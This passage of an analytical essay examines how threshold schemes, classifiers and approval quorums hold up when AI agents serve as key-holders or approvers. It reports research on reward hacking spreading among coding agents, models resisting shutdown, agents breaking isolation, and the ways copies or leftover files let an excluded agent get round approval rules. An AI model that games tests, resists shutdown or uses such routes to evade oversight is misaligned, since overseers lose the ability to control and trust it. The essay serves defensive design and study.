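The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that allows up to a thousand daily failures. The figure also applies only to requests like the ones they tried, and an attacker will look for different ones. Shamir's scheme needs no such test, because its proof of secrecy covers every possible attack on a single share.

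Anthropic reports that its June classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. According to Anthropic, the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks, so it combines training with classifiers and later analysis of how people use the model. This analysis may catch an attacker on a hosted service well before the sixty-ninth attempt, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can try as often as they like without being monitored.

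In another design, a program outside the model decides what the user can access. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, trained small add-on modules on separate bodies of data and activated only those that matched the user's permissions. If the system never loads a module, no prompt can extract what that module learned. The protection then depends on the program that selects the modules, which is a policy checker and needs true information about the user. This design is also easier to apply to a collection of documents than to a general skill such as finding flaws in code, which a model may learn from all its training.

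### The three places compared

| | Key for encrypted weights | Hosted service | Trained condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can count on | nobody can read the weights before the key's release | no answer to an account that fails the check | a low failure rate on requests like those tested |
| Whom the owner must trust | K, and then everyone who receives the weights | the provider, and account holders who keep others out | the trainers and testers, and whoever supplies facts about the user |
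| Testing the condition again | impossible once the weights are out | at every request | at every request, but only from what the prompt contains |
| If X joins unnoticed | X can use the model and copy it | X can use it until someone closes the account | X can use it as the others do |

An owner who wants to be able to exclude people later should therefore keep the weights. Training and classifiers are useful in a hosted service, because they limit what X can get through somebody else's account. If the owner hands over the weights, even to a group that has passed every check, one member willing to help is enough to give X access.

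## AI agents as members of the group

An AI agent can hold a key or approve a request as easily as a person can. The proofs about shared control apply to both, because they represent every party by a letter such as A or X. But anyone who relies on such a scheme makes four assumptions about what that letter stands for:

- It is one thing, with one key.
- It can be counted, so two signatures mean two approvers.
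- It keeps its share to itself until it agrees to act.
- It contributes nothing while it is absent.

People satisfy these assumptions imperfectly. An agent consists of a model's weights, its instructions and any notes it has saved, and its operator can copy all of that in minutes.

### One share, many copies

Suppose that B, in the two-out-of-three scheme with the secret 7, is an AI agent with the share (2, 2). If its operator starts a hundred copies, each has the same share in its memory. Together they still have only one point on the line, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Similarly, a million copies of an agent without the key cannot forge a signature or decrypt a file.

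Copying makes a share harder to keep secret, because each copy or backup is another place it can leak from. An agent that can read its share may also repeat it in an answer or write it to a log.

If two copies of one AI agent each hold a share, they can reach a threshold of two although only one model has judged the request. NIST (2019) describes threshold schemes as secure even if an attacker controls some number f of the n components. An attacker who has bribed one human key-holder still has to bribe the second. But if two agents run the same weights under the same instructions, a malicious document that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so a single attack can raise the number of compromised components from zero to two. The security proof is still correct, but it only covers attackers who control fewer parties than the threshold.

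### Four meanings of "agent X is absent"

There is no settled way to count AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that identifying each system by its hardware does not solve the problem, because one machine can run several models.

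An absence condition requires deciding which agents count as the same member. Suppose agent X has asked for wider permissions, and two of the agents A, B and C must approve while X is absent. A runs the same weights as X, B runs a different model from X's developer, and C runs a model from another company.

| "X is absent" means that | Who may approve | What gets round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| nobody signs with X's key | A, B and C | a copy of X with a new key |
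| the running program X has no access | A, B and C | a copy started from X's saved state |
| no approver runs X's weights | B and C | a slightly retrained version of X |
| no approver comes from X's developer | C alone, which is too few | another company's model that follows X's notes |

The right definition of X depends on why the rule excludes it. If a thief has X's key, rejecting that key is enough. If X might defend its own work, the rule should also cover copies that share its memory. A flaw in the model is a reason to exclude everything that runs the same weights, and a commercial interest is a reason to exclude the developer's other models as well. Some evidence supports the broadest version. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those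 from the same company or with the same architecture.

Arbel and colleagues, writing about legal liability, argue that the boundary between agents should follow their goals. They compare two pairs of twins. In the first pair, Betty does not care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna will not deter Betty. In the second, both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. Excluding one twin in the second pair from a vote would achieve nothing if the other could take her place.

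A policy checker cannot determine an agent's goals from its signature. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models may treat a copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but it is too little evidence to justify an access rule. More practically, they propose a digital certificate that links every action to an entity with a known human owner. An absence condition could then require that no approver act for X's owner. A checker could test this against a register, although two owners may still run copies of the same model.

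### What an absent agent leaves behind

Keeping agents apart is difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating. Agents can also influence each other through the files they leave, even if they don't run at the same time.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. In the team experiments, agents could open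 a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

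These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. In the audit experiment, the teammate that had originally cheated was not running. Vaid had placed code from an earlier run in the record, and 96% of agents cheated when there was no audit note. The teammate had no vote, sent no messages and was absent by any ordinary test, but its file still changed what the other agents did.

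An agent's own history also affected whether it cheated. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so restarting the agent removed most of the effect.

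Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. This time no code carried a label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By the fourth round after the planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating where honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

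Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect therefore varies greatly between models. Approving a request is also a different task from writing code, so the same percentages may not hold for approvers. But if A and B read X's files before they vote, X can influence the vote while absent. To enforce a true absence condition, the operator would have to start A and B afresh and block their access to X's files.

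### When approvers make the same mistakes

Approvers that never communicate can still fail together. Suppose any two of three approvers can authorise a request, and each wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two approve a harmful request is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%, and the second and third approvers add no protection. (Even 10% is not the maximum. If errors always came in pairs, with each of the three pairs failing on a different 5% of requests, each approver would still be wrong 10% of the time, but the group would be wrong 15% of the time.)

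Real approvers usually fall between independence and complete overlap. For two approvers with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones (when the error rates are equal). With both rates at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

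Three approvers need a further assumption. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that the correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. A simple assumption is that all three approvers act as one on a fraction ρ of requests and independently on the rest. The formula for two approvers still holds, and the chance that at least two of the three are wrong becomes

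0.1ρ + 0.028(1 − ρ) = 0.028 + 0.072ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Under the simple assumption, these correlations give wrong-approval rates of 5.4% and 4.7%, about twice the rate for independent errors.

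Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar correlation, 0.39, among nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

For three approvers, the same formula gives about 1.7 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the higher accuracy that independent votes would have given.

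Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Agreement on wrong answers does not translate directly into wrong approvals, because there is only one way to approve a harmful request. For approvals, it matters more whether models fail on the same cases. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though this estimate rests on only 17 problems. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of linked programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed on 16% of the chains, or about 45,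 whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The assumed error rate of 10% may also be too low for hard cases. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that had passed ordinary tests. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the 55 changes that failed a stricter test, depending on the model and its effort setting. For 32 of those changes, the stricter test may have required more than the original request did. If errors were independent, a two-out-of-three rule would let through 43% of bad changes at a 45% error rate, and it would do worse than a single approver at error rates above 50%.

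### People also collude and leak

A defender of AI approvers can reply that people have the same faults. Directors lend each other their keys, leak documents and agree on decisions before meetings. An absent director may leave a memo that settles the vote, and colleagues who trained together may share blind spots. Cryptography never prevented any of this, so it is unfair to hold agents to a stricter standard.

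The reply is right about collusion and leaks. A and B can follow X's advice whether X is a person or a program, and a signature shows only which key made it. People and AI agents differ more in how they can be counted and how independent they are. An operator can suspend one copy of an agent while another copy votes, but a person can't be both suspended and in the meeting. An operator can also start a hundred copies with one command, while recruiting a hundred corrupt officials is slow and risky.

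Human errors are correlated too, but apparently less so. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Most of these models are now old. Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models gives reason to doubt that newer ones are more independent, but anyone who plans to use a particular group of models should measure how correlated their errors are.

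Copying also has advantages for the organisation that runs the agents. It can test thousands of copies on requests whose correct answers it knows, to estimate how often its approvers fail together before giving them any power. It can also restart an agent without its old notes, as Vaid did, whereas it has no way to make a director forget a memo.

### Human quorums, mixed developers and keys in hardware

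An organisation can let agents advise but count only human approvals. X's consent then does not count, although X may still write the summary that both people read. A busy approver may also let an agent do the approving, and the checker will accept the signature as a valid human one.

Human attention is limited as well. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people catch surface faults in code but often miss deep logical ones, and cannot keep up with the amount of code that AI tools write. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in people only when the agent is unsure or a change passes a set level of risk. The evidence on agents as reviewers counts against this plan. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. A human quorum makes most sense for rare and serious decisions, such as access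 to a model's weights, where a slow review does little harm.

Using approvers from different developers helps, but not reliably. In an experiment in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one review with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than the mixture. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of classifier the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

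Accuracy matters more than variety in the two-out-of-three example. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces wrong approvals from 5.4% to 4.7%, while halving each approver's error rate with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces them to 2.3%. Adding weak models for variety can also increase errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

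A separate hardware device can hold agent B's key. B sends the device a request and receives a signature, but never has access to the key, so copying B does not copy the key and B cannot leak it. If the device signs each request only once, a hundred copies of B still count as one approver. The operator can also suspend B by cutting its connection to the device.

A simple device will sign for any copy of B that can reach it. With attestation, it can check the fingerprint of the program and weights before signing. It should accept only fingerprints on an approved list, because a list of forbidden ones would miss a version of X with a single changed weight. Attestation does not show whether B's judgment is independent of A's, or whether B has just read a file that X wrote.
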